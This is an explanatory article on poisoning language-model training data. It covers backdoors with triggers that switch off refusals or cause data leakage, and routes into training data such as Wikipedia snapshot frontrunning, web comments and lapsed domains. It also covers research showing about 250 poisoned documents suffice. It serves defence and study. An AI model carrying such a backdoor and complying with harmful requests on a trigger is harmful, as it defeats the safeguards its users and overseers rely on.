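# Poisoned training data in language models: how it weakens safeguards and leaks data, and how to defend against it

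## What data poisoning is and where a language model takes in data

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. It learns to do this from examples such as web pages, books, computer code, answers that contractors write, and ratings from people who compare answers. Data poisoning means adding crafted examples to this training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker can sometimes do this without breaking into the developer's computers, by putting text in a place where the developer collects data.

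Data poisoning is older than language models. By 2004 many e-mail programs filtered spam with statistical classifiers that kept learning from each user's mail, so spammers were also writing training data. John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on one such filter at MIT that year; by his own account in Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), one failed and the other worked but was impractical. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, mixed common English words into spam so that a filter would learn to treat them as signs of spam. The share of real spam among the messages it flagged fell from 84.7% to 67.1% in one configuration and from 94.5% to 84.5% in another, though they saw no immediate danger because the big spammers would have had to cooperate. By 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting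 Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, could make a popular filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages, though those messages were very long. Users soon notice when a filter throws away legitimate mail, but Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed how to hide the damage. Their classifier read street signs normally but mistook a stop sign with a sticker on it for a speed-limit sign. Other researchers applied the method to language models, and by 2024 they had planted hidden behaviours through instruction data, preference ratings and pretraining text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, review that work and report that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour at every model size they pretrained.

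### The stages of training

Most language models in use have gone through several rounds of training, each with its own data and its own suppliers.

| Stage | Data | Who usually supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Very large amounts of raw text, of mixed quality | Anyone who publishes on the web |
| Instruction fine-tuning | A much smaller set of requests with good answers | The developer's staff, contractors, makers of shared datasets |
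| Preference training | Prompts, and human judgements of which answer is better | Paid raters, sometimes a large pool of participants |
| Customer fine-tuning | Examples from one trade, firm or task | The customer, or whoever sold or gave the customer the data |

In pretraining, the model reads a passage and predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right token a little more likely. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. Nobody can commission that much writing, so developers scrape it from the web, and most of the people who wrote it don't know it is being used for training.

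After pretraining, a model mostly just continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Instruction fine-tuning trains it on example requests paired with suitable responses, including refusals of harmful requests. This dataset is small and developers choose it more carefully, but it can still be poisoned. Outside contractors often provide the data, and Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate them, though researchers have studied the practicality of this much less than that of poisoning web data.

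In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer they would prefer. The developer then trains the language model on prompts to produce answers that the reward model scores highly (this is reinforcement learning from human feedback). An attacker among the raters can affect the language model without writing any of its training text, because false ratings distort the reward model used to train it. Instruction fine-tuning and preference training make up most of post-training, the developer's work on the model after pretraining.

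Customer fine-tuning happens after release. An organization such as a hospital or bank trains an existing model further on its own examples, either by downloading the parameters or by uploading data to a service that the developer runs. A customer may deliberately upload harmful examples to remove the model's refusals, or may unknowingly introduce a backdoor by training on a purchased dataset. The customer also inherits any poison from earlier training stages, whose data it has usually never seen.

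Attackers can also compromise a model without touching its training data. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, sort attackers by what they can access: the fine-tuning data, the model's parameters, an adapter (a small add-on set of parameters that users download and merge), or only the upload form of a fine-tuning service. Changing parameters directly or publishing a doctored adapter counts as model poisoning. It may have the same effect on the victim as data poisoning, but inspecting the victim's own data would not reveal it. Most commonly, the research that Li and colleagues survey assumes that the attacker controls the training data.

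### Backdoors and triggers

Suppose a museum runs an assistant that answers visitors' questions in English. As a prank, someone secretly adds examples to its fine-tuning data in which questions containing the word "marigold" get answers in German. After training, the assistant still answers questions about opening hours and tickets in English, but it answers in German when a visitor asks about a painting of marigolds.

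The switch to German is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Here the trigger is the word. Gu and colleagues define this formally. Let *P*(*x*) equal 1 if the input *x* has the property the attacker chose, and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants a model that is at least as accurate on the buyer's own test data as the buyer demands, and whose output differs from an honestly trained model's wherever *P*(*x*) = 1.

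Under that definition, *P* can pick out something other than a word. Li and colleagues list triggers that are single tokens, long templates, themes and cues carried over from another language, and conclude that a trigger is better understood as a conditional pattern than as one string. This makes defense harder, because searching the data for odd strings will miss a theme, and ordinary users can set off a theme without knowing it is there.

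### Three measurements

To measure a backdoor, a tester needs three sorts of input. Suppose the museum tries 400 questions on its assistant, and by now knows the code word:

| Questions | Number | English answers | German answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 200 | 199 | 1 | Clean accuracy: 199/200 = 99.5% |
| With the trigger | 100 | 8 | 92 | Attack success rate: 92/100 = 92% |
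| With a similar word, such as "marinade" | 100 | 88 | 12 | Near-trigger accuracy: 88/100 = 88% |

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it shows the attacker's behaviour. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs resembling the trigger on which it still behaves normally, so it measures how precise the backdoor is. An attacker wants all three to be high. The 12 German answers to questions about marinades give the museum its best chance of discovering the backdoor, because someone may notice the behaviour without using the exact trigger. The museum can't rely on such errors, because in some of the pretraining runs by Souly and colleagues, near-trigger accuracy dipped after poisoning and recovered as training went on.

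Attack success rate and clean accuracy are hard to interpret separately. An assistant that answered every question in German would have an attack success rate of 100%, but its clean accuracy of zero would show that it had no backdoor. Results should also be compared with those of an unpoisoned model, since a clean assistant might occasionally answer in German. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) therefore records each attack's success rate, along with performance on the normal task before and after poisoning.

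For a backdoor that targets refusal, clean accuracy is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses when the trigger is absent, and attack success rate is the share that it answers when the trigger is present. Testers can look for such a backdoor only after the model has learned to refuse, because a model that has only been pretrained will continue harmful text anyway and has no refusals for a backdoor to switch off. Souly and colleagues give this as a reason for using language switching in some of their pretraining experiments.

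### Why ordinary benchmarks miss a backdoor

The museum could fill in the middle row of its table only because it knew the trigger word. Researchers know the trigger because they planted it. A developer or buyer examining a finished model normally does not, and so can measure only clean accuracy, which the attacker has deliberately kept high.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and in effect it measures clean accuracy. If a trigger appears in one in a million ordinary questions, a benchmark of 10,000 questions has about a 1% chance of containing it (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000). Failing one such question would lower the model's score by 0.01 percentage points.

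Experiments support this arithmetic. Souly and colleagues tested a backdoored version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on eight standard benchmarks of language and reasoning. Compared with the clean model, it scored slightly higher on four of the eight, and its largest change was on a logic test, where it scored 22.0% instead of 23.0%. The backdoor had weakened during further clean training before the benchmarks were run, so this was not the hardest possible test of whether a backdoor changes the scores. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that already refuses harmful requests, to comply with them when the trigger was present. It still refused when the trigger was absent, so it would have passed a safety benchmark made of plain harmful requests. Its general abilities stayed close to those of a model fine-tuned on clean data.

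Image classifiers had shown the same pattern eight years earlier. Gu and colleagues' baseline street-sign detector, which had no backdoor, scored 90.0% on average, and three backdoored versions scored 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% on clean images. Yet each of the three classified more than 90% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who ran the whole training process and so had more control than someone who can only contribute data. But as they point out, a validation set without triggered images cannot show how a model classifies them, and this is true for either attacker.

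Benchmarks detect crude poisoning that makes a model worse at everything, as the word-stuffed spam did to the filters. But normal benchmark scores are only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

### Three kinds of damage

Backdoors can make a model produce gibberish or recommend insecure code. The harms that matter most for safeguards and privacy are lost refusals, training-data leakage and context leakage. Distinguishing these three is useful because different people have to prevent them.

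A model can lose its refusals either in general or only when a trigger is present, as in the Llama experiment. Li and colleagues call the general case safety alignment drift and include excessive refusal of harmless requests in the term. Because drift appears without a trigger, ordinary safety tests have a fair chance of finding it. Drift can also occur without an attacker. In Li and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on entirely benign examples could weaken the safeguards of a model that had already learned to refuse.

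Leakage takes two forms, depending on whether the secret is in the model's training data or in what the model receives while in use. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on old discharge letters, and staff then use it to summarise today's correspondence. If the model reproduces one of the old letters, that is training-data leakage. It relies on memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce particular passages from its training data, and poisoning can make it worse. If the model instead reveals a letter that a nurse opened this morning, that is context leakage. The context consists of the instructions, documents, messages and tool results that the model receives while in use. Although this morning's letter was not in the training data, a poisoned model can have learned to disclose such material long before the letter was written.

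Vassilev and colleagues put both kinds under the single heading of privacy compromise, which suits a taxonomy, but the hospital needs to distinguish them. Deleting the old letters from its database does not remove them from the model's parameters, but the hospital can keep today's letter from leaking by never showing it to the model. Either kind becomes exfiltration when the private data reaches someone who is not entitled to it, so a model that repeats a nurse's own document back to her has not exfiltrated anything.

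### How poisoning differs from prompt injection

Another well-known cause of context leakage is prompt injection, which people often confuse with poisoning. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into the input of a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker can type them directly or, in indirect prompt injection, hide them in a web page or e-mail that the model will later read for someone else. Vassilev and colleagues explain that these attacks work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so it can treat text it was given to read as a command.

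Poisoning alters a model's parameters and requires influence over its training data. An attacker using prompt injection only needs to be able to send the model a message or edit something it will read, and the parameters stay the same. An injected instruction stops working once it is out of the input, unless the system has stored it and feeds it in again. A backdoor created by poisoning persists in every copy of the model and every application built on it, and deleting the poisoned document after training does not remove it.

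Papers define poisoning differently. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* includes attacks on retrieval, in which someone plants text in a collection that the model searches while answering. Li and colleagues exclude attacks that work only through prompts, examples or retrieved text. Their definition is more useful to a defender, because cleaning the collection fixes a retrieval attack but does not repair a model whose parameters have been altered.

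Backdoors and injected instructions both depend on something in the input, so a single odd answer may not show which attack caused it. Giving the same input to a version of the model saved before the suspect training can help tell them apart. An injected instruction will often work on the earlier version too, because any model that follows instructions may follow it. The word "marigold" would have no special effect on the museum's earlier assistant, which had not yet been trained to respond to it.

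## Finding out who can write to the training data

For years, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker had already placed text in the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined Wikipedia and ten widely used image datasets, and concluded that a person with little money and no inside knowledge could place chosen content in them. Later researchers have studied whether outsiders could do the same through ordinary web pages. There is much less evidence about whether poisoned data could come from the people who write and rate examples for a developer, or from the data that customers supply themselves.

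### Web pages

Anyone with a website can publish text that may end up in a pretraining dataset. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion pages gathered since 2007. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes in unusual detail how part of that archive was turned into training data. Of the roughly three trillion tokens in the Dolma corpus, about 81% come from Common Crawl, 13% from the code-sharing site GitHub and 3% from the discussion site Reddit. Anyone can open an account and post on GitHub or Reddit. Commercial developers publish far less about their data, so Dolma is only a rough guide to what they use.

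A page has to pass several automatic checks before it enters the training data. Soldaini and colleagues kept pages that a classifier judged to be in English and deleted paragraphs that recurred across many pages, which together removed 84.2% of the material by size. They then used rules to filter out text that does not look like prose, and classifiers to filter out hateful and sexual content. These checks examine only the text, not who wrote it or why, so a fluent page that makes a false claim has a fair chance of passing. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) add in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that nobody can realistically verify documents by hand at this scale.

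### Encyclopedia snapshots

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers undo most vandalism quickly. Training datasets, however, use a copy of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, not the live site. If the copying process reaches an article after a malicious edit and before the correction, the bad text stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues call timing an edit this way frontrunning, and it was feasible because the copying followed a predictable schedule.

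The researchers used 18 months of public edit records, without editing anything themselves, to work out how quickly volunteers reverse bad edits. They compared this with when copies of Wikipedia are made and estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of the documents in English Wikipedia. They call this estimate conservative, but it leaves out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive addresses, which they expect would keep a real attacker below it. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias are often more exposed because their copying times are easier to predict, and datasets in those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

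Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order, or delay each copy so that it includes trusted moderators' corrections. Judging by English Wikipedia's edit records, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits reversed in time from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, acknowledged the weakness before the paper was published.

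Zhang and colleagues used the 6.5% figure to estimate how much of a whole pretraining dataset an attacker could reach through Wikipedia alone. They took Wikipedia to be 4.3% of the data used for OLMo, an open model trained on Dolma:

6.5% × 4.3% ≈ 0.28% (Zhang and colleagues give 0.27%)

That would be well above the 0.1% of poisoned data that they used in most of their experiments. But the 4.3% looks like a mistake. In Soldaini and colleagues' own breakdown of Dolma, Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply 4.3 *billion* tokens out of 3,059 billion, or 0.14%. With that share the result is about thirty times smaller:

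6.5% × 0.14% ≈ 0.009%

Developers sometimes repeat Wikipedia during training because they consider it good text, which would raise the figure. But if the rest of Dolma stayed unchanged, they would have to include Wikipedia about 32 times to reach 4.3%. Both calculations also treat 6.5% of documents as if it were 6.5% of tokens, and only part of an altered article may be poisoned.

Even the smaller figure leaves Wikipedia vulnerable. Dolma contains 6.2 million documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, and 6.5% of that is about 400,000. If Wikipedia's defences stopped 99.9% of an attacker's attempts to poison those documents, about 400 would still get through, which is more than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoors.

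### Comments on other people's sites

Wikipedia is well guarded, but most pretraining text comes from millions of other sites. Many of these let visitors leave comments, so an outsider can add text to a page without owning the site. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of that text would reach a training dataset.

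Graf and colleagues also avoided touching live sites. They searched 181,857 archived pages from Common Crawl for comment sections and replaced the existing comments in their stored copies with short test passages. They then ran the pages through the software used to build Dolma 3, a later version of Soldaini and colleagues' corpus. The table shows the results for each stage, with the running product in the last column.

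| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion from web page to plain text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reached them, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, so they could barely tell planted comments from real ones. The final 0.13% is small, but it is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%). Graf and colleagues calculate that getting 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset would require trying between 100,000 and a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

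The final share is probably an overestimate for an ordinary attacker, because the first row counts every page with comments as one where a stranger could post. In a separate count from the same crawl, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment software, about 23%, accepted posts from people without an account. If that proportion held for the pages in the table, the final share would fall to about 0.03%. Spam protection on a site's own server, which Graf and colleagues could not see in archived pages, would lower it further. Other developers' crawlers and filters may give different results.

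They applied the same method to advertising and found that it doesn't work as a way to write to the training data. They found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots on archived pages, because the adverts load only when a browser runs the page's code. When they opened 10,000 pages in a full browser, most adverts appeared inside sealed frames that text extraction doesn't read, and none of the readable text in the remaining slots came from an advertiser.

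To test whether poisoned text changes a model, Graf and colleagues also trained small models on poison that favoured one company over a rival. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, their largest model, at 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of test comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Instruction fine-tuning shrank the gap to less than three percentage points. The bias appeared without any trigger, so the experiment doesn't show that comments can plant a backdoor. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in better prose before training. In a separate test, this destroyed almost all artificial-looking poison but left about two-thirds of the plainly worded claims intact.

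### Public datasets

Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a label or caption. Maintainers publish the addresses instead of the content because of storage costs, copyright and privacy. Users then download the items themselves, perhaps years later. By then, the owner of a web domain may have let it lapse, and whoever buys it can put something else at the same address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content.

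In 2023 an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of several hundred million captioned images, by spending $60 a year on lapsed domains. Collecting the image addresses for COYO-700M took nearly a year, so some domains had already lapsed when it was released. On that day, someone could have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000 in total. To check whether anyone would download poisoned images, Carlini and colleagues bought a few lapsed domains from each dataset, served no images from them and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a simulation on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

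These results all concern images, and the attacker could not change the captions. A text dataset made up of links has the same weakness, but Carlini and colleagues did not measure one. After they warned the maintainers, those of six of the datasets studied added integrity checks, which let a user detect that a file has changed.

Other datasets come as complete files. An outsider can publish one and hope that people adopt it, or contribute to one that accepts submissions from volunteers. A poisoned contribution to a volunteer dataset may also make a model leak other people's records. Popularity is weak evidence that anyone has read a dataset. Before using one, a team should find out who could add examples, who approved them, and whether the file it downloads is the same one that others examined.

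### Contractors, user feedback and customer uploads

Post-training data is much harder for a stranger to reach. An attacker would need a job writing examples or rating answers, or the cooperation of someone who has one. Zhang and colleagues note that developers often verify this data by hand and curate it heavily. They conclude that access to it would allow stronger attacks but is harder to get than access to the web. In earlier experiments on instruction data and preference ratings, the researchers already controlled the tampered examples. The results therefore show what a dishonest contractor could do to a model, but not how easily an attacker could become one or how often a reviewer would notice the tampering.

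Users can influence a model if the provider trains on their conversations or their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An outsider then needs only an account, or many accounts. Protection against this depends on the provider's rules, which customers usually can't inspect. Customers can ask whether ratings are used in training, how much weight one account can have, and whether a person reviews the examples chosen using the ratings. Until they have answers, they should assume that outsiders can influence the training data this way.

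A fine-tuning service is built to accept customers' data, so a hostile customer needs only an account. Li and colleagues point out that such a customer can only upload examples and observe the output through the service. An outsider who wants to damage a customer's model has to poison that customer's data before the upload, for instance through a document that an employee pastes in. The provider may scan the upload, but only the customer can find out where each example came from.

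### Attempts outside the laboratory

The best-documented attempt to influence chatbots through the open web is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the AI Incident Database. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder reports that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, researchers from the American Sunlight Project named the tactic "LLM grooming", though they call influencing chatbots only the network's *potential* intent. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by spreading their narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark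 is good evidence of his own hopes, but weaker evidence of what the network's operators intended.

Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) first reported NewsGuard's test of whether the network had influenced chatbots. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread, and they repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) describes a smaller academic audit in which four chatbots answering 13 prompts repeated disinformation 5% of the time and referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites 8% of the time. All four were also among NewsGuard's ten, but the two audits used different questions, so neither rate can be generalized to all chatbots.

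Neither rate measures poisoning, because many chatbots search the web before they answer and may only be summarising a Pravda article that the search returned. Lawfare describes how this happens with "data voids", subjects that fringe sites cover heavily and reliable sites barely cover, so a search returns mostly falsehoods.

A tester can often tell whether a false claim came from search or from training by asking the same model the same question with search switched off. If the claim disappears, it probably came from search. The model also cannot have learned the claim in training if the claim first appeared after the developer finished collecting the training data.

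DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) comes closer to showing an effect on training. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council that studies influence operations, searched Common Crawl and found articles from the Pravda network, the Russian broadcaster RT and Glassbridge, an operation close to the Chinese government. In some cases it also got a major open-weights model, one whose parameters anyone can download, to reproduce the material almost word for word. If the prompt did not supply the passage, it was most likely in the model's training data. But a model that can reproduce an article does not necessarily repeat its claims to ordinary users. Wikipedia has also been targeted. According to Riddle Russia, the French agency Viginum documented a systematic effort to insert links to Pravda sites into its articles.

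Other people corrupt what they publish as a protest or to protect their work. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes *Nightshade*, which alters images so that a small number of them can distort what an image generator learns about a subject. Some website owners serve nonsense text to the programs that collect pages for AI companies. Quality filters are best at removing crude nonsense, so it may have little effect on finished models.

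None of these cases is a confirmed backdoor in a production model. Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used lapsed domains to poison two of the datasets they studied. The only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements, and they knew of no real attack on any web-scale dataset at the time. The later propaganda cases show that hostile text reaches training data and that at least one model has probably memorised some of it, but they do not show a hidden behaviour that a trigger would activate. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because a successful backdoor would be hard to notice.

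### A data inventory for a hospital

An organisation can find its own exposure by listing every source it trains on and tracing each one back to the people who can change it. Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that drafts discharge letters and answers questions from staff. It downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on 20,000 examples. Its inventory might look like this:

| Source | Examples | Who can write to it | Who checks it before training | What the hospital does next |
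|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded base model | Unknown | Anyone on the web, plus the developer's contractors and raters | The developer, by methods it doesn't publish | Record the exact version and where it came from; test the model |
| Old discharge letters | 12,000 | Doctors and secretaries; also patients and outside clinics, through pasted e-mails and referrals | A doctor signed each letter for its medical content | Mark passages that came from outside |
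| Questions and answers from a contractor | 3,000 | The contractor's writers and any firm it hires | A nurse reads 5% | Ask for a writer's name on every example; have the nurse sample each writer |
| Public dataset of medical questions | 4,600 | Anyone with an account on the original forum; whoever maintains the file | Nobody | Leave it out until someone has reviewed it |
| Drug leaflets downloaded from a list of links | 400 | The manufacturers, or the new owner of any lapsed domain | Nobody | Get the leaflets from the manufacturers and keep dated copies |
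| Staff ratings of the assistant's answers | 0 so far | Anyone with a staff login | Nobody | Keep them out of training until someone is responsible for reviewing them |
| Treatment guidelines that the assistant searches | Not training data | The guideline editors | The pharmacy team | List them separately, as text the assistant retrieves |

The fourth column matters most. The doctor's signature is a weak check against poisoning, because the doctor was confirming a patient's treatment and had no reason to look for odd text in a pasted e-mail. The nurse's random 5% sample could also miss poisoned examples. If 30 of the contractor's 3,000 examples were poisoned, there would be about a one in five chance that the sample contained none of them (0.95^30 ≈ 0.21), and she might not recognise the ones she did read.

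The hospital should start with the public dataset and the leaflets, because together they make up a quarter of its examples, strangers can write to both, and nobody at the hospital has read either. Far more strangers can write to the base model's training data, but the hospital can't inspect or change that data, so it has to rely on the developer's account and on its own tests of the model.

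## Estimating how much poisoned data is enough and whether it survives later training

An outsider who poisons training data has to insert enough text, and the behaviour it teaches has to survive later training. For years researchers expressed the amount as a percentage of the training data. Nelson and colleagues controlled 1% of a spam filter's training messages, and Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the text in most of their pretraining experiments.

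If an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned, large models are well protected, because developers train them on more text. Under the Chinchilla rule, a common rule of thumb, developers train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, which comes to 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 billion for one with 13 billion. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the data would have to place 12 million tokens in the smaller model's data and 260 million in the larger model's, or about 7,000 and 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

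The earlier pretraining experiments couldn't test this assumption. Zhang and colleagues trained every model, from 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens, so a 0.1% share of poisoned data always meant 100 million tokens. Nobody could tell whether the share or the amount determined whether the attack succeeded.

### A test with 72 models

Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the data by holding the number fixed while the clean data grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and data. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the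 data, using three random seeds for each count, for a total of 72 models.

The poison was meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this using perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict token by token. They had the models continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size.

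The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the shares are easy to work out:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% of the smallest model's data

420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% of the largest model's data

The same poison worked on the largest model even though it made up a share of the training data about 22 times smaller than in the smallest model. If the attack had depended on that share, the largest model would have needed roughly 5,400 poisoned documents to match the smallest.

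Model size and data grow together under the Chinchilla rule, so larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples might have cancelled out a real dilution by the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the data are evidence against this, because success was similar when the amount of data changed but the model size did not. However, those runs cover only a fourfold range, and developers often train far past the Chinchilla rule. Zhang and colleagues describe their 100 billion tokens as about 5% of the full training run for OLMo, which implies some 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 300 per parameter for a model with 7 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test 250 documents at a ratio close to that.

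Souly and colleagues tested no number of poisoned documents between 100 and 250, so the threshold for this behaviour and these models is somewhere in that range. Other behaviours and models may have different thresholds.

They found the same pattern in Pythia with a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They resumed training from a version saved halfway through pretraining and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. After training on the same number of poisoned examples, runs had similar attack success rates, whatever the share. In another test, they poisoned three saved versions of Pythia that had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text. All three learned the backdoor from about the same amount of poison.

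The way poisoned examples were distributed across batches also mattered. When a single batch held many of them, the model had to see more in total for the attack to work. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and a batch produces only one update however many poisoned examples it holds.

### The same result in fine-tuning

If a reviewer finds that 99.9% of the 100,000 examples in a fine-tuning dataset are sound, 100 bad ones still remain. Fine-tuning datasets are small enough that such a percentage can look reassuring.

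To see whether those 100 would matter, Souly and colleagues trained Llama on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, varying how many of them carried the backdoor against refusals. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the success rate, and making the dataset a hundred times larger made little difference. They then used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo that made it switch languages. At all three dataset sizes, the success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. The evidence for the largest dataset is weaker because cost limited most of those settings to a single run.

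They also searched for a formula that fitted the Llama results. With *n* examples in total, of which *k* are poisoned, it was:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*k*)

The exponent 0.86^*k* shrinks with each extra poisoned example, and as it approaches zero, the size of the dataset stops mattering. By this formula, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples to keep the same success rate when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The best formula for the Pythia runs did not include dataset size. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit data in this range, so these formulas summarize the experiments and shouldn't be used to extrapolate to much larger datasets.

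The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how the model is trained. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, the number that GPT-3.5-turbo needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. GPT-3.5-turbo also needed more poisoned examples than Llama to comply with harmful requests. They couldn't determine why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains models.

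Developers can draw only limited conclusions about safeguards from the Llama experiment because the clean examples used to enlarge the datasets were harmless requests with ordinary answers. Souly and colleagues did not test whether adding many more refusals would have weakened the backdoor. Refusals train a model against harmful compliance far more directly than recipes or history answers do.

### Why more clean data may not help

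Training on a clean example mostly corrects a model's behaviour on similar inputs. If the trigger never appears in the clean data, no clean example pairs it with a normal answer, so the clean data does little to counteract the poisoned examples.

Suppose the training data for the museum's assistant includes 50 poisoned examples that pair the word "marigold" with a German answer, and that one in 10,000 of the museum's genuine questions also mentions marigolds and gets an English answer. The last column shows the share of all marigold examples that have German answers.

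| Clean questions | Clean questions about marigolds | Poisoned questions | Share of marigold examples answered in German |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 50 | 98% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 50 | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 50 | 33% |

The extra clean data dilutes the poison here because some of that data contains the trigger. If the trigger were a made-up word that no visitor used, the last column would be 100% in every row. A constant count is therefore most plausible for rare triggers. If the trigger is a common topic, the number of poisoned examples needed may grow with the dataset, more in line with the percentage view. The experiments by Souly and colleagues used rare strings, so they don't show how many examples a common topic would take.

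This bookkeeping is incomplete. It would predict that one poisoned document is enough, since one document out of one is also 100%, yet 100 documents failed. A model needs repeated examples before it reliably learns an association. Its behaviours also share parameters, so clean training can disturb a backdoor even when the trigger never appears in the clean data.

### What theory predicts

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) offer a mathematical explanation for the finding. They reduce the network to a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes, which lets them solve the problem exactly. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points by a distance α in a chosen direction, and gives them the wrong label. The shift is the trigger, and α is its strength. They then calculate how large α must be, as π shrinks, to keep the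 attack's success rate the same.

How much poisoned data an attack needs depends on whether the neuron can learn a new feature of the data. If the neuron can only add up its inputs, the trigger slightly shifts the average, and its effect grows with πα², where π is the fraction of the data that is poisoned and α is the strength of the trigger. If the neuron has a trainable squared term, that term can become a detector for the trigger, and the effect grows with πα⁴. To keep the effect constant as π shrinks, α has to grow as π^(−1/2) in the first case but only as π^(−1/4) in the second. With a hundredth of the poison, the attacker needs a trigger 10 times as strong against the simple neuron and about 3.2 times as strong against the feature-learning one. In a test based on images of handwritten digits, with 1% of one class poisoned and the same trigger, the attack succeeded 97% of the time against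 the feature learner and 15% of the time against the simple model.

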